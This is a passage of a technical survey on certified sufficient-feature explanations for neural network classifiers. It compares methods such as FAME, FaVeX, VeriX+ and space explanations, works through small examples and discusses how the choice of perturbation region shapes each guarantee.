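With the bound h ≥ 0, FAME can free features 2 and 3 at once, leaving {1}, the minimum subset. With the bound h ≥ x2 + x3 − 1, it can free any one feature, because −1.5 + 1 is negative, but it cannot free two.

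The bound h ≥ x2 + x3 − 1 frees fewer features than h ≥ 0, even though it is exact at (1,1,1), where B trails by 1.5, and h ≥ 0 is off by 1 there. The number of features a bound frees depends on how it behaves when the free features take their worst values.

### Choosing the group

FAME is designed to free as many features as possible while keeping every rival's score below that of the predicted class. For each rival i, the gain_ij values of the freed features j must add up to less than −base_i. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to fit as many items as possible into a limited space. Here, each freed feature takes up space in several knapsacks at once, one for each rival.

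With only two classes there is one budget, and the best choice is to free the features with the smallest gains first. With more classes, the problem is NP-hard. A mixed-integer solver can handle moderate sizes, but Boumazouza and colleagues also propose a greedy rule. For each feature, the rule calculates what share of each rival's budget it would use, takes the largest share, and frees the feature for which this figure is lowest. They illustrate the choice with three features and two rivals:

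| Feature | Gain for rival 1 (budget 10) | Gain for rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The rule frees feature 3 first and then feature 1. Freeing feature 2 as well would bring the total to 12, which exceeds the first rival's budget of 10, so feature 2 stays fixed. No choice could free more than two features, because freeing all three would exceed the budget.

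In the experiments, one round of the greedy rule was roughly ten times faster than the mixed-integer solver and left at most about nine more features fixed on average.

### Limiting how many features vary

CROWN's bounds get looser as the region grows. If CROWN has to allow for every feature varying at once, the bases may leave little or no budget. FAME therefore computes the bounds over a smaller region, in which at most m features differ from their original values. Any group of up to m features that passes the certificate is safe to free, because every input that changes only those features lies in the region.

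In the three-input network, setting m = 1 means that x2 and x3 cannot both fall. Their sum stays at 1 or above, so the ReLU is always active and the bound h ≥ x2 + x3 − 1 is exact. However, with this limit FAME can free only one feature in that round.

FAME tries every m from 1 up to the number of features still fixed and frees the largest group it finds. It then recomputes the bounds over a region where the freed features vary together with at most m others, and repeats until it can't free any more features. Finally, it tests the remaining features individually with CROWN.

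A user no longer has to supply a traversal order in advance, which Boumazouza and colleagues present as eliminating the order. The greedy rule still ranks the features by their gains, though, and its choices affect which subset the method returns. This ranking uses more information than an order set at the start, because the gains depend on the region and change after each round.

### Minimal relative to a verifier

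When FAME stops, CROWN cannot certify the removal of any remaining feature. Boumazouza and colleagues call the result an "abstract minimal explanation". It is minimal relative to CROWN's bounds, but a smaller explanation might still be sufficient for the network. In the three-input network, a program that used only h ≥ x2 + x3 − 1 might free feature 2 and return {1,3}. It could not remove anything else with that bound, even though {1} alone is sufficient.

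The same qualification applies to any search whose verifier is incomplete or times out. De Palma and colleagues note that the usual definition of a minimal explanation assumes a complete verifier.

FAME can close the gap with an exact step at the end. For each feature that is still fixed, it first runs a quick gradient-based attack, which varies that feature along with those already free to look for a change of decision. If the attack succeeds, the feature has to stay fixed. FAME then passes the remaining features to VeriX+, which uses Marabou to settle them.

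A subset that is minimal only relative to a loose bound can have fewer features than a truly minimal one. When features are tried in the order 1, 2, 3, exact deletion on the three-input network frees feature 1 and returns {2,3}. A search with the bound h ≥ 0 cannot prove that freeing feature 1 is safe, so it keeps feature 1, frees the other two and returns the smaller subset {1}.

### FAME compared with VeriX+

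Boumazouza and colleagues tested FAME on four networks that the VeriX+ team had trained, with ε = 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB. Each entry in the table gives the average number of features in the subset and the average time. The FAME columns use the greedy rule, and only the first and last result columns give subsets that an exact verifier proved minimal.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME, one round | FAME, repeated rounds | FAME with exact step |
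|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC | 280.2 / 13.9 s | 448.4 / 0.4 s | 225.1 / 8.8 s | 224.4 / 13.7 s |
| MNIST, CNN | 159.8 / 56.7 s | 190.3 / 0.5 s | 122.1 / 5.6 s | 113.5 / 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, FC | 313.4 / 56.2 s | 243.2 / 1.0 s | 332.7 / 5.3 s | 332.7 / 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, CNN | 338.3 / 185.0 s | 379.3 / 1.4 s | 322.4 / 7.4 s | 322.4 / 138.1 s |

The table does not fully support Boumazouza and colleagues' claim, in the abstract, of "consistent gains in both explanation size and runtime". On the fully connected GTSRB network, FAME's subsets averaged 333 features, while VeriX+'s averaged 313. FAME with the exact step was also barely faster than VeriX+ on the fully connected MNIST network.

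The paper's largest speed-up is a factor of 25, on the convolutional GTSRB network, where FAME took 7.4 seconds and VeriX+ took 185. But the 7.4 seconds do not include proving that the subset is minimal. With that proof, FAME took 138 seconds and was about 1.3 times faster than VeriX+.

The exact step removed very few features. On the convolutional GTSRB network, it resolved about 220 undecided features per image and removed none. On MNIST, it removed an average of fewer than one of 44 undecided features for the fully connected network and about nine of 104 for the convolutional one. FAME's subsets were therefore nearly minimal on these networks before the exact step, but a user could only learn this by running it.

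On the fully connected GTSRB network, one round took one second and left 243 features fixed, fewer than VeriX+ or any later stage of FAME. Repeated rounds should free more features, but they left 333 fixed, and Boumazouza and colleagues do not explain the increase. The one-round result shows that the minimal subsets for this network were, on average, far from the smallest possible.

FAME's advantage on MNIST may also depend on how the comparison was run. Wu and colleagues reported average VeriX+ subsets of 180 and 101 pixels for what appear to be the same two networks and ε. Those averages are well below the 280 and 160 reported for VeriX+ in this table, and also below FAME's own 224 and 114. Both papers leave out images for which no pixels need to be fixed, but they may have used different images.

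### A residual network

The four networks in the table have only 20 ReLUs each, although the abstract describes the test networks as "medium- to large-scale". ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network, is a better test of FAME's scalability. It has five convolutional layers and two residual blocks, each of which adds its input to its output. Boumazouza and colleagues explained 100 of its decisions with ε = 2/255 on a data-center GPU. VeriX+ with Marabou consistently ran out of time or memory on this network.

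One round of FAME freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, because CROWN's bounds over the initial region were too loose. With repeated rounds and the limit on how many features vary, FAME freed 476 pixels, or 46% of the image, in about 32 minutes. The mixed-integer solver freed 478, so the greedy rule did little to limit FAME.

However, the paper reports an average of only 241 free pixels for the full pipeline. The final tests can only free more pixels, so the lower average may come from a different set of images. Taken at face value, it means that 783 pixels, or 76% of the image, stay fixed on average.

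Readers learn little about the decision from an explanation that includes most of the image. Boumazouza and colleagues attribute the excess mainly to loose bounds and expect α-CROWN to reduce it, so some of those pixels may be unnecessary. No exact method finished on this network, so they could not measure how many more pixels could be left out.

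## Making repeated queries cheaper and reporting undecided features

A search for a small sufficient subset can send the verifier hundreds of queries about the same network and input. Consecutive queries often differ by one free feature, yet most verifiers start each one from scratch. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban built a search program, FaVeX, that reuses work from one query in the next. They also changed what the search reports when the verifier runs out of time, and on their largest network this saved more time than the faster search did.

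### Carrying work over between queries

Branch-and-bound splits a hard query into cases, in which particular ReLUs are active or inactive. FaVeX saves the list of cases and starts the next query from it. In one example, the verifier first split on neuron 13 and then split the inactive case on neuron 11. The next query, which freed one more feature, therefore started with three cases:

- neuron 13 active
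- neuron 13 inactive, neuron 11 active
- both inactive

Freeing another feature enlarges the region, so the earlier proofs do not apply to it and the verifier has to calculate a new bound for every case. Together, the cases still cover all the possibilities, so proving each one proves the query. A badly chosen list can slow the search but cannot cause a false proof. FaVeX discards lists that grow beyond a set length, because working through thousands of old cases can take longer than starting again.

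FaVeX also reuses results from failed searches for counterexamples. Each search changes the free features step by step to reduce the margin, so even a failed search ends at a point where the margin is low. For the next query, FaVeX holds the features that were already free at their values in that point and varies only the new one. In the three-input network at (1,1,1), suppose that feature 1 is free and the search has ended at (0,1,1), where the margin is 0.5. When feature 2 becomes free, FaVeX keeps x1 at 0 and varies only x2. Setting x2 to 0 lowers the margin to −0.5, so (0,0,1) is a counterexample. FaVeX runs 128 of these narrow searches in parallel, and if they all fail, the verifier continues with the full query.

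The third change reduces the time spent on batches. Like VeriX+, FaVeX begins with a binary search that tries to free many features at once, but it gives each batch only a tenth of the usual time limit. After the first failed query about a single feature, FaVeX stops using batches and tests the remaining features one at a time. Large batches rarely pass after that point because the traversal order puts the features that should be easiest to free first.

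De Palma and colleagues tested each change on FC-50x2, the network with two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. The table gives the average time per explanation over 100 images. Each row from the third onwards adds one change to the row above it.

| Search | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 243 s | 688 s | 468 s |
| Binary search | 146 s | 477 s | 198 s |
| + saved cases | – | 275 s | 111 s |
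| + narrow counterexample search | 58 s | 55 s | 25 s |
| + switch to one at a time (FaVeX) | 48 s | 30 s | 14 s |

(The MNIST column has a gap because the verifier passed those queries to a mixed-integer solver before making any splits, so it had no cases to save.)

All five searches used the same verifier and order, and their subsets were almost the same size. On CIFAR-10, FaVeX was 14 times faster than binary search. The narrow counterexample search contributed most, a factor of 4.4, and the other two changes contributed a factor of about 1.8 each. The subsets averaged 204 features, and each feature needs its own counterexample, so finding them quickly matters a great deal.

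### Undecided features

Queries often time out on larger networks. When one does, the usual search keeps the feature fixed and moves on to the next. The queries that follow can then time out too, because each covers a region much like the last, with one untested feature swapped for another.

De Palma and colleagues' alternative, the "verifier-optimal robust explanation", sorts the features into three groups:

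- irrelevant features, which the verifier has proved can all be free together
- features for which the verifier found a counterexample
- undecided features, for which it found neither

The last two groups together form the explanation. It is still a sufficient subset because the verifier has proved that the decision holds when all other features are free. The main change is that undecided features become free in every later query, which enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find. If the verifier always reaches an answer, no features are undecided and the result is an ordinary minimal subset.

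De Palma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small network trained on nine-feature breast cancer data. They try the features in numerical order with ε = 0.6.

| Feature tried | Usual search | Search with undecided features free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | proved irrelevant | proved irrelevant |
| 6 | counterexample | counterexample |
| 7 | timeout, stays fixed | timeout, undecided, free from now on |
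| 8 | proved irrelevant | counterexample |
| 9 | timeout, stays fixed | counterexample |

The usual search returns {6,7,9}, with a counterexample only for feature 6. The new search returns {6,7,8,9}, with counterexamples for features 6, 8 and 9.

Feature 8 illustrates a weakness in the new definition. The usual search proved that features 1 to 5 and 8 can all be free, so {6,7,9} is a sufficient explanation without feature 8. The new search found a counterexample for feature 8 only because feature 7 was free too. De Palma and colleagues argue that counterexamples found in combination with undecided features highlight "clearly decisive" features, but their own example shows that such a feature can be unnecessary. A counterexample found this way proves only that the decision can change when the feature varies along with all the irrelevant and undecided ones, not that the feature has to stay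 fixed.

Proofs also become harder to obtain after the first timeout, because the verifier can prove a later feature irrelevant only over a region where the undecided features vary too. A proof for that region would show that the undecided features could have been free from the start. In the experiments, this increased the size of the explanation by less than 3% on average.

### Results on larger networks

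De Palma and colleagues compared the two definitions on two convolutional networks, CNN-3 with about 25,000 ReLUs and CNN-7 with about 230,000. They used FaVeX for both definitions, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. Under the usual definition, FaVeX found no counterexamples on either network, so every feature it reported was undecided.

| Network and dataset | Usual: undecided | Usual: time | New: counterexample | New: undecided | New: time |
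|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | 248 | 2,690 s | 160 | 94 | 613 s |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 461 | 8,984 s | 210 | 252 | 1,151 s |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 452 | 14,318 s | 207 | 249 | 4,447 s |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 731 | 25,487 s | 467 | 266 | 6,533 s |

For CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, the time per image fell from about seven hours to less than two. A counterexample ends a query at once, but an undecided query can run until its time limit.

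The figures for CNN-7 are averages over only three images per dataset, and those for CNN-3 over ten. The explanations are also very large. For CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, they contain 733 of the 1,024 pixels (72%), and the pixels with counterexamples alone cover 46% of the image. De Palma and colleagues show a single MNIST digit where the pixels with counterexamples cover a small part of the image, and they interpret those pixels as suggesting how it could turn into a different digit.

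Whether a pixel has a counterexample or remains undecided can also depend on the traversal order, even for the same network and image. With VeriX+'s order, CNN-7 had 522 pixels with counterexamples and 214 undecided on CIFAR-10, instead of 467 and 266, although the total hardly changed.

Most of the techniques that made FaVeX fast on FC-50x2 helped much less on CNN-7. The next table repeats the earlier comparison for CNN-7, using the new definition throughout.

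| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 7,980 s | 6,869 s |
| Binary search | 9,165 s | 8,284 s |
| + saved cases | 9,116 s | 8,231 s |
| + narrow counterexample search | 5,407 s | 8,305 s |
| + switch to one at a time (FaVeX) | 4,447 s | 6,533 s |

Saving cases made almost no difference. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the networks having so many ReLUs that a split that helps with one query is unlikely to help with the next. On CNN-3 with MNIST, removing the cap on saved cases raised the time from 613 to 786 seconds.

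The narrow counterexample search still helped on MNIST, where it also raised the number of pixels with counterexamples from 151 to 196, but it did not help on CIFAR-10. Only testing features one at a time saved time on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it mostly offset the slowdown from binary search. On CIFAR-10, FaVeX finished just 5% sooner than the simplest search, and three images are too few to establish that difference. Nearly all of the improvement from 25,487 seconds to 6,533 came from the new definition.

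### Learned conflicts

FaVeX saves the verifier's splits but repeats the proofs. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) also save some of the proofs' conclusions. Whenever their verifier proves that a combination of ReLU cases, such as "neuron 1 active and neuron 4 inactive", contains no counterexample, it records that combination as a conflict.

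In later queries, a solver for Boolean logic compares the conflicts with the verifier's current cases. If neuron 1 is active and neuron 4 is inactive, the verifier can skip the case without further calculation. If neuron 1 is active and neuron 4 is not yet fixed, the solver concludes that neuron 4 must be active in any counterexample, which saves a split.

A conflict remains valid only if the new region lies inside the old one. In the three-input network, suppose feature 1 is free while features 2 and 3 are fixed at 1. The input to the ReLU is then 1, so the inactive case is impossible and the verifier records it as a conflict. If features 2 and 3 later become free, the inactive case contains the counterexample (0,0,0), which a verifier still relying on the conflict would miss.

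This restriction is awkward for explanations because a search that frees features one at a time never moves to a smaller region. After a success it frees another feature as well, and after a failure it swaps one free feature for another. Binary search does move to a smaller region when a batch fails, because it then tries to free only part of that batch, and the new query can reuse the conflicts from the failed one.

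Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and tested it on three tasks. The 1.9 speed-up in the abstract comes from checking a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller, not from explanations. In that task, the verifier repeatedly cuts the input region into smaller pieces, so every new query can inherit conflicts. Average time fell from 84 seconds to 44. On the second task, finding the largest ε at which a decision holds, it fell from 316 seconds to 234, a speed-up of 1.35.

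For explanations, the team used a convolutional GTSRB network and let free features take any value. Only 70 of the 1,000 images produced conflicts that a later query could reuse. On those 70, the subset at the time limit averaged 844 features with conflict reuse and 849 without. The verifier recorded 92 conflicts per image, but they led to only 2.3 skipped cases or deductions. One likely reason is that the recorded conflicts often include ReLU cases that played no part in the proof, and longer conflicts match fewer later cases. Elsaleh and colleagues leave shortening the conflicts to future work.

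### Simplifying mixed-integer encodings

The 2018 deletion algorithm builds one mixed-integer encoding for the whole input range and uses it for every query. The encoding has a 0-or-1 variable for every ReLU that could be either active or inactive in that range. But most features are fixed in the early queries, so many ReLUs can no longer switch between the two states. If x2 is fixed at 1 in the three-input network, the ReLU's input equals x3 and can never be negative. The encoding can then set h equal to x3 without a 0-or-1 variable.

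*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* describes a search that runs interval bound propagation with the current fixed values before each query. If the intervals prove sufficiency, the search frees the feature being tested without calling the solver. Otherwise, it compares each neuron's new interval with one calculated precisely after training and keeps the tighter bound at each end. It then removes the binary variables it no longer needs and passes the simplified encoding to the solver. The search returns the same minimal subset as the original method.

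The largest percentage reduction in time was on a dataset of small digit images with 64 features. For a network with six layers of 12 neurons, the total time for 180 explanations fell by 89%, from 3,505 seconds to 376. For 20 MNIST images and a network with six layers of eight neurons, the total time fell from 9,171 seconds to 2,513, or from about 459 seconds per image to 126.

However, the new search was slower on eight of the 14 networks, most of them very small. With four layers of eight neurons on MNIST, the total time rose from 1,456 seconds to 2,444. The paper's timings show that the extra steps can take up most of the run, although it describes them as adding "minimal overhead" compared with the solver time they save. On the six-layer MNIST network, solver time fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13, so nearly all of the remaining 2,513 seconds was spent calculating bounds and rewriting constraints.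 A faster implementation of those steps could save much more time.

Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, simplify the encoding by cutting a feature's range in half. Each half allows tighter limits on the neurons and may need fewer 0-or-1 variables. A feature can be free only if the decision holds in both halves, so one counterexample in either half is enough to keep it fixed. The number of pieces doubles with each feature sliced, so they stopped at three features, which give eight pieces.

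Queiroz and colleagues tested networks with 16 neurons per layer on five tabular datasets. With four layers and three sliced features, the time fell by 40% on heart disease records and 37% on the Australian dataset, but rose by 35% on hepatitis records and 19% on a car dataset. With only two layers, slicing never saved time. They chose the features at random and suggest that a better choice could make the savings more consistent.

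### The largest networks explained so far

CNN-7, with 17.2 million parameters, appears to be the largest network with reported certified sufficient subsets. With FaVeX and the new definition, one explanation took an average of about 74 minutes for MNIST and 109 minutes for CIFAR-10, using a single GPU and six processor cores. On MNIST, FaVeX took 21 seconds for a network with 20 ReLUs, 48 seconds for one with 100 and about ten minutes for CNN-3, though ε also rose from 0.1 to 0.25 across these experiments.

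Other recent work on larger architectures offers weaker or different guarantees. The subsets that Boumazouza and colleagues computed for a residual network are minimal only relative to CROWN's bounds. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) introduces ViTaX and applies it to residual networks for MNIST, the largest with about 694,000 parameters. ViTaX's explanations get smaller as ε grows, from 476 features to 238 on one network. The smallest sufficient subset cannot shrink as ε grows, so ViTaX must be certifying a different property.

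CNN-7 is also a misleading guide to the size of network that verifiers can handle, because its developers trained it specifically to make robustness proofs easier. Much smaller networks can still be too hard to verify. According to *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), VeriX failed on most image classification tasks when the networks had 200 neurons per hidden layer and free features could take any value, although it performed well on medical data.

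## Which inputs the guarantee covers

A certificate of sufficiency covers only the inputs in its perturbation region, so a subset of features can be sufficient for one region but not for another. Researchers have mainly used three kinds of region: the full range of every free feature, a ball of radius ε around the input being explained, and, for text, a box around the embeddings of similar words.

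### The choice of ε

In the three-input network at (1,1,1), every feature has its highest allowed value, so a free feature can only decrease, to a minimum of 1 − ε for radius ε. Setting ε = 1 gives it the full range. The table shows the worst margin for each choice of fixed features.

| ε | None fixed | {1} fixed | {2} or {3} fixed | {2,3} fixed | Minimal subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 | the empty set |
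| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | {1}, {2,3} |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | {1}, {2,3} |

At ε = 0.4, the decision holds with nothing fixed. At ε = 0.6, fixing any one feature is enough. At ε = 0.8, fixing feature 2 alone is no longer enough, because A scores only 0.4 at (0.2, 1, 0.2).

The claim "feature 2 guarantees the decision" is therefore meaningless without a value of ε. The exact limits on ε are 0.5 for the empty set and 0.75 for {2}, while {1} is sufficient at any ε. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) ask how to find the values of ε at which a decision's explanations change. With these values, a user could see the range of ε over which each guarantee holds, but finding them takes more verifier queries.

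Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Distance-Restricted Explanations*, prove that a subset sufficient at one ε is also sufficient at every smaller ε. The number of minimal subsets, however, can rise or fall as ε grows. In the table it rises from one to three and then falls to two, although Huang and Marques-Silva wrote that it never falls.

The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. In the table, each feature may change by up to ε independently of the others, so the region is a box. If instead the sizes of the three changes may total at most ε, the decision holds for any ε below 1.5 even with no features fixed, because the margin of 1.5 shrinks by at most the total change.

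If the region is very large, every feature may have to be fixed. In an example from Huang and Marques-Silva, the features can be any real numbers, and a classifier outputs class 1 when x1 is between 0 and 2 and x2 + x3 is at most 4x1. At (1,1,1), a large enough change to any one feature changes the class, so the only sufficient subset contains all three. If the changes are limited to a total of 1, fixing x1 is enough, because x2 + x3 can't exceed 3 and the limit is 4.

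ε has no standard value. Huang and Marques-Silva write only that the choice depends on how much coverage or robustness the user wants. The MNIST experiments described earlier used values from 0.007 to 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Subset sizes from experiments with different values are not directly comparable.

### Empty subsets and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input within distance ε of the explained one that the network classifies differently. If no such input exists, the empty set of features is sufficient and, as Izza and colleagues point out, there is no contrastive subset.

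An empty subset at ε = 0.4 means that no combination of input changes of up to 0.4 can overturn the small network's decision. It does not mean that the network ignores its inputs, since all three affect A's score. No other subset gives a stronger guarantee at the same ε, but the empty one does not help a user tell the features apart.

Fixing a sufficient subset rules out any adversarial examples. The features that an adversarial example changes form a contrastive subset. At ε = 0.6, the only minimal contrastive subset in the small network is {1,2,3}, so an attacker has to lower all three features. At ε = 0.8, lowering features 1 and 2, or 1 and 3, is enough.

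Huang and Marques-Silva named these subsets "distance-restricted explanations" and used the connection to compute them with Marabou, an existing robustness tool. They explained the decisions of 45 aircraft collision avoidance networks, each with five input features and 300 ReLUs, on three random inputs per network. Explanations took longer to compute at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 0.05.

They describe this as more than a tenfold increase in network size over earlier formal explanations, which were limited to networks with a few tens of ReLUs. But the earlier explanations covered the full range of every free feature, so part of the gain came from proving a weaker guarantee. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) presents this as a trade-off in which the user gives up global validity for a local guarantee that standard robustness tools can check.

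### Nearest words

For text, an ε-ball around a word's embedding may contain no other word, and its radius means little to a reader. La Malfa and colleagues therefore built most of their regions from real words. For each free word, they found the k words with the closest embeddings and used the smallest box containing those embeddings.

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and the nearest words lie at (0, 0), (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1). The box then runs from 0 to 1 in both dimensions. A proof for boxes like this covers every way of replacing the free words with their neighbors, including all of them at once.

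The box also contains points such as (1, 1) that match none of these words. La Malfa and colleagues define the region as the whole box, although Wu and colleagues describe it as a finite set of neighboring words. A guarantee over the whole box is stronger than one about real words alone, but it may require a word to stay fixed because of a counterexample that no text could produce.

The embeddings also influence what the guarantee covers. La Malfa and colleagues used embeddings trained on the sentiment task, and this training places words that signal the same sentiment close together. The nearest neighbors of "excellent" are likely to be other words of praise, so the guarantee may not cover a replacement that reverses the tone.

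The experiments produced explanations for the networks' decisions on 40 texts from each of three datasets: film reviews from SST and IMDB, and posts from Twitter. The texts had 10 to 100 words, and each embedding had only five numbers. The networks had at most 20,000 parameters and classified between 69% and 89% of test examples correctly.

To find the shortest sufficient subsets, they used the hitting-set algorithm described earlier and added random attacks that change as few words as possible. These attacks produce small contrastive subsets, which narrow down the candidates faster. For the review "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected", with ε = 0.05, the attacks cut the time from 115 seconds to 10. Another algorithm, which searches for the largest set of words that can be left free, took 0.44 seconds on the same review, but on a different text it took 931 seconds, while the hitting-set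 algorithm with attacks took 159.

Larger regions made the explanations longer and much slower to compute. In a test with ε-balls, the reported length rose from 5 words at ε = 0.01 to 7.5 words at ε = 0.1. The time for the faster algorithm rose from 8 seconds to 42 minutes.

The region can also affect whether a decision counts as biased. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if changing only protected words, such as people's names, within the region can change the decision. Every sufficient subset then contains at least one protected word. They report such bias for a review that names the actor Salma Hayek and the director Julie Taymor, using boxes around the 375 nearest words. With fewer neighbors, the boxes would be smaller and the same decision might not count as biased.

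### Unrealistic inputs and tiny changes

Full ranges and small balls have opposite weaknesses. If free pixels can take any value, the region includes images of random static, and a counterexample made of static can force a pixel into the explanation. The guarantee can also cover meaningless images, as when three white pixels led a network to classify an image as a zero. Wu and colleagues warn that unbounded changes can make explanations too coarse to be useful.

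An ε-ball excludes most of these images, but it also excludes most of the changes that people care about. With ε = 0.05 on MNIST, a black pixel can only become a very dark gray, so the free pixels can't gain or lose a pen stroke, as they would if someone wrote the digit differently.

Ideally, the region would contain every realistic input, near or far, and nothing else. Verifiers normally treat every input as possible, but Izza and Marques-Silva point out that inputs may instead have to satisfy explicit constraints, or may follow a probability distribution.

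Domain constraints can rule out impossible combinations of inputs, such as a patient whose age at diagnosis is higher than their current age. Suppose x2 and x3 in the small network are always equal because two columns of a table record the same measurement. Fixing x2 then also fixes x3, so {2} is sufficient over the full range and {2,3} is no longer minimal.

*Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2022) treats a classifier as undefined on inputs that violate the constraints. Gorji and Rubin prove that the resulting explanations are no longer than explanations computed without the constraints, and are sometimes shorter.

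Someone still has to supply the constraints. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) extracts them from a dataset with rule-learning algorithms and reports which rules each explanation relied on, so a person can check them. But a learned rule may have exceptions. If the input (0,1,0) does occur, the constrained guarantee for {2} does not cover it, and the network outputs B. For images, nobody knows how to write down rules that separate all photographs from static.

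**In-distribution explanations.** A second model can replace written rules for deciding which inputs the guarantee covers. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) studied classifiers paired with an out-of-distribution detector, which judges whether an input resembles the training data. The decision only has to hold on inputs that the detector accepts.

The choice of detector can provably have a strong effect on how hard a decision is to explain. For example, checking whether a subset of features is sufficient is normally easy for a decision tree. But if the detector is a neural network, the verifier also has to determine whether the detector accepts any input that would change the tree's decision, which is as hard as verifying a neural network. The guarantee also depends on the detector's accuracy, because it does not cover realistic inputs that the detector wrongly rejects.

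**Probabilistic sufficiency.** Probabilistic definitions keep unrealistic inputs in the region but let some of them change the decision. In the small network, suppose the free features are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With x2 fixed at 1, the decision is A unless x1 + x3 is at most 0.5, which happens one time in eight. Fixing x2 therefore preserves the decision with a probability of 87.5%, so {2} would count as sufficient at a threshold of 85%. With nothing fixed, the probability is about 65%.

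Wäldchen and colleagues and *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* use definitions of this kind. Huang and Marques-Silva thought practical methods were unlikely for deep networks.

This approach no longer rules out rare failures, since (0,1,0) still changes the decision when only x2 is fixed. The percentage also depends on the distribution. Independent random pixel values look like static, so a 99% guarantee under that distribution may reveal little about photographs.

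**Smoothing.** Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, obtain guarantees without a verifier by changing both the set of inputs covered and the network. They mask every feature outside the explanation and ask whether revealing some of them can change the decision. They also replace the network with its average output over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ.

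Revealing one more feature only matters when the random mask keeps it. If class scores lie between 0 and 1, each average score therefore changes by at most λ. Suppose the top class leads by g. Revealing r features can lower its score by rλ and raise a rival's by the same amount, so the decision holds as long as

2rλ < g.

With λ = 0.1 and a lead of 0.5, the decision is safe when any two features are revealed.

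This calculation works for networks of any size, but the guarantee applies to the averaged network. In this example, that network receives only about a tenth of the unmasked features at a time, which can make it less accurate. The guarantee is also limited to inputs in which each feature is either masked or has its original value.

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for heavy smoothing by revealing features at random and estimating how often the decision stays the same. By a standard statistical bound, 185 samples are enough to estimate this rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of the network's size. However, sampling can miss a rare combination of features that changes the decision.

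### Letting the explaining features vary

All of these guarantees hold the explaining features at exact values, a limitation that Darwiche's "general reasons" avoid by using ranges.

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues) starts with a minimal subset of features and widens each fixed value into a range. The program extends one feature's range in small steps until the decision can change, goes back one step, then moves to the next feature. Each step requires another sufficiency check.

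They illustrate this with a student whose final score is

max(0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, project).

Every mark runs from 0 to 10, and a final score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. The student scored 5 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on homework and 8 on the project, for a final score of 8.

The quiz and project marks form a minimal sufficient subset. With 5 on the quiz, the weighted sum cannot exceed 8.5, and the project mark keeps the final score at 8 or above. Widening the values in steps of 0.2 gives a range of 0 to 6.6 for the quiz and 7 to 8.8 for the project. Every student within those ranges gets a B, whatever their exam and homework marks.

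Izza and colleagues tested the method on random forests, which combine many decision trees, for 35 tabular datasets. Widening an explanation took 7.7 seconds on average. The number of inputs covered grew by an average factor of between 5 and 5 × 10^38, depending on the dataset. The largest factors are less impressive than they look because gains multiply across features. For example, doubling the ranges of 20 features increases coverage about a millionfold.

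Random forests are also an easier case than neural networks. A tree compares each feature with a limited list of thresholds, so the program can treat all the values between two neighboring thresholds as a single value.

The order in which the features are widened matters here too. With x2 and x3 as the explaining features in the small network, the network predicts A for every x1 if x2 + x3 is greater than 1.5. Widening x2 first, in steps of 0.1, gives it the range 0.6 to 1, and x3 then can't be widened by even one step. The values of x2 and x3 that satisfy the condition form a triangle, so no single pair of ranges can cover all of them without including values that don't.

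### Space Explanations

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) allows regions of any shape. A Space Explanation is a logical formula over the features, such as x2 + x3 > 1.5, that guarantees the class for every input that satisfies it.

Their tool finds these formulas through Craig interpolation, a technique from logic that applies to two statements that contradict each other. For the small network, the statements are:

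- P: the input is (1,1,1).
- Q: the input is within the allowed ranges, and the network does not choose A.

An interpolant is a formula that follows from P, contradicts Q and uses only variables that appear in both, which here are the input features. It is therefore true of the explained input and false of every input that changes the decision, as the guarantee requires.

The solver constructs the interpolant from its proof that P and Q contradict each other. In the small network, Q implies that x1 + h ≤ 0.5 and that h ≥ x2 + x3 − 1. Combining these inequalities eliminates h:

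x1 + x2 + x3 ≤ 1.5.

Every counterexample satisfies this inequality, but (1,1,1) does not. Its negation, x1 + x2 + x3 > 1.5, is therefore an interpolant. A different proof, which uses h ≥ 0, gives x1 > 0.5. Each formula covers half of the input space, and an input belongs to class A exactly when it satisfies at least one of them.

*Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues) compares the forms of explanation on another network with three inputs, each between 0 and 4. At the point (1,1,3), fixing x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 is sufficient, but this covers only the line of inputs along which x2 varies. The ranges x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 3 cover 19% of the input space, and the formula x1 + x3 ≥ 4 covers 50%.

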